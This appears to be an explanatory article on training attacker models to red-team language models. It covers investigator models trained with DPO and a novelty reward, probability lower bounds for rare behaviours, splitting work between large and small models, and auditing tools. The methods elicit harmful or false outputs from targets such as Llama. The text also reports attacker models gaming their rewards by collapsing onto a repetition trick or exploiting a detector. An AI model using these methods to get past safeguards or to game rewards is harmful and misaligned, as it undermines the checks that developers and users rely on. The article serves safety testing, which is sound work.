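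One method first gives the target ordinary prompts, records its answers, and trains an investigator model to guess each prompt from its answer. It then refines the investigator with DPO, preferring whichever of two prompts makes the wanted answer more likely. Some of these DPO runs collapsed onto one trick, asking the target to repeat the wanted answer, which works but teaches the tester nothing.

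Their remedy is to train a series of investigators, each starting again from the model trained on ordinary prompts. Every new investigator gets the reward

log p_target(y | x) − λ · log p_earlier(x | y)

where x is the prompt, y is the wanted answer, and p_earlier is the average of the investigators so far. Suppose a request to repeat the text scores −1 on the first term and a lead-in that makes the text a natural continuation scores −4. If the earlier investigator gave the request a log-probability of −5 and the lead-in −60, then with λ = 0.1 the totals are −0.5 and +2, and the lead-in wins. The second term is a novelty bonus with a memory, but it compares new prompts with what earlier investigators would write instead of measuring embedding distance. A separate term for fluency keeps the investigator from collecting the bonus with gibberish.

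Active Attacks also restarts the attacker and pools the results, but it changes the target instead of the reward. Li and colleagues' version doesn't require retraining the target, but it needs the probabilities that the target assigns to text, which a company selling access to its model may not reveal.

Li and colleagues report that their investigator models had a 100% success rate on part of AdvBench against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% against a version of Llama-3.3 70B. The investigators also made targets state falsehoods 85% of the time and show odd behaviours taken from a psychology manual more than 80% of the time. Their prompts were more varied than those from plain DPO and more effective than those from the model trained only to guess prompts. Each baseline was probably compared on its weaker measure, so the results show a good compromise between variety and effectiveness more than a win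 on both. One trained investigator also handles many goals, so training doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

Rare behaviours are harder, because an attacker that never sees a success has nothing to learn from. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk by Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann, the answer is a lower bound on how likely the behaviour is, which gives a smoother reward. Such bounds usually rest on a second model, q, that writes answers showing the behaviour. For answers y drawn from q,

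log P(behaviour | x) ≥ average of [log s(y) + log p_target(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

where s(y) is the judge's probability that y shows the behaviour. Suppose the target gives such an answer a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ after prompt A and e⁻³⁰ after prompt B. Neither prompt would produce that answer in any affordable number of tries, yet B earns ten points more than A, so training has a direction to follow. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that carries Transluce's summary of its work, lists Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models as targets. These all have public weights, which fits the need for the target's probabilities.

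This brings trained attackers closer to what auditors look for, but someone still has to name the behaviour in advance. An investigator trained to elicit bottled-water recommendations would probably succeed, but an auditor or a person would first have to think of bottled water.

### Dividing the work

That suggests having a large prompted model do the naming and a small trained one do the repetitive attacking. Padmakumar and colleagues already do this. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the material for the attacker's instructions and the judge's questions, and an 8-billion-parameter attacker turns the instructions into attacks. The large model runs only while preparing the instructions, so the compute it uses hardly depends on how many attacks the small one writes afterwards.

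The large model's suggestions also seem to reduce how often the small model exploits its reward. In early experiments, an attacker trained on a single goal with a hand-written detector as the reward wrote simpler attacks and more often exploited the detector. Little of this happened once the attacker worked from varied instructions and a judge scored it using questions for each goal.

This division of work can also fail when the large model writes the attacker's instructions. On some new goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored 0% because the instructions had changed the goal so much that the attacks no longer aimed at what the detector measured. More attacks would not have helped, and a tester who read only the success rate would have concluded that the target was safe.

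The reverse arrangement gives the auditor a trained attacker as a tool, but this may not help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help their auditor. They attribute this to the auditor using a tool too little, failing to separate useful output from noise, or failing to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. One tool, which altered the target's internal activations to make it more honest, lowered the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The batch tools helped most, and a trained attacker could write the prompts for them, but a collapsed attacker would fill the auditor's context with many versions of the same attack.
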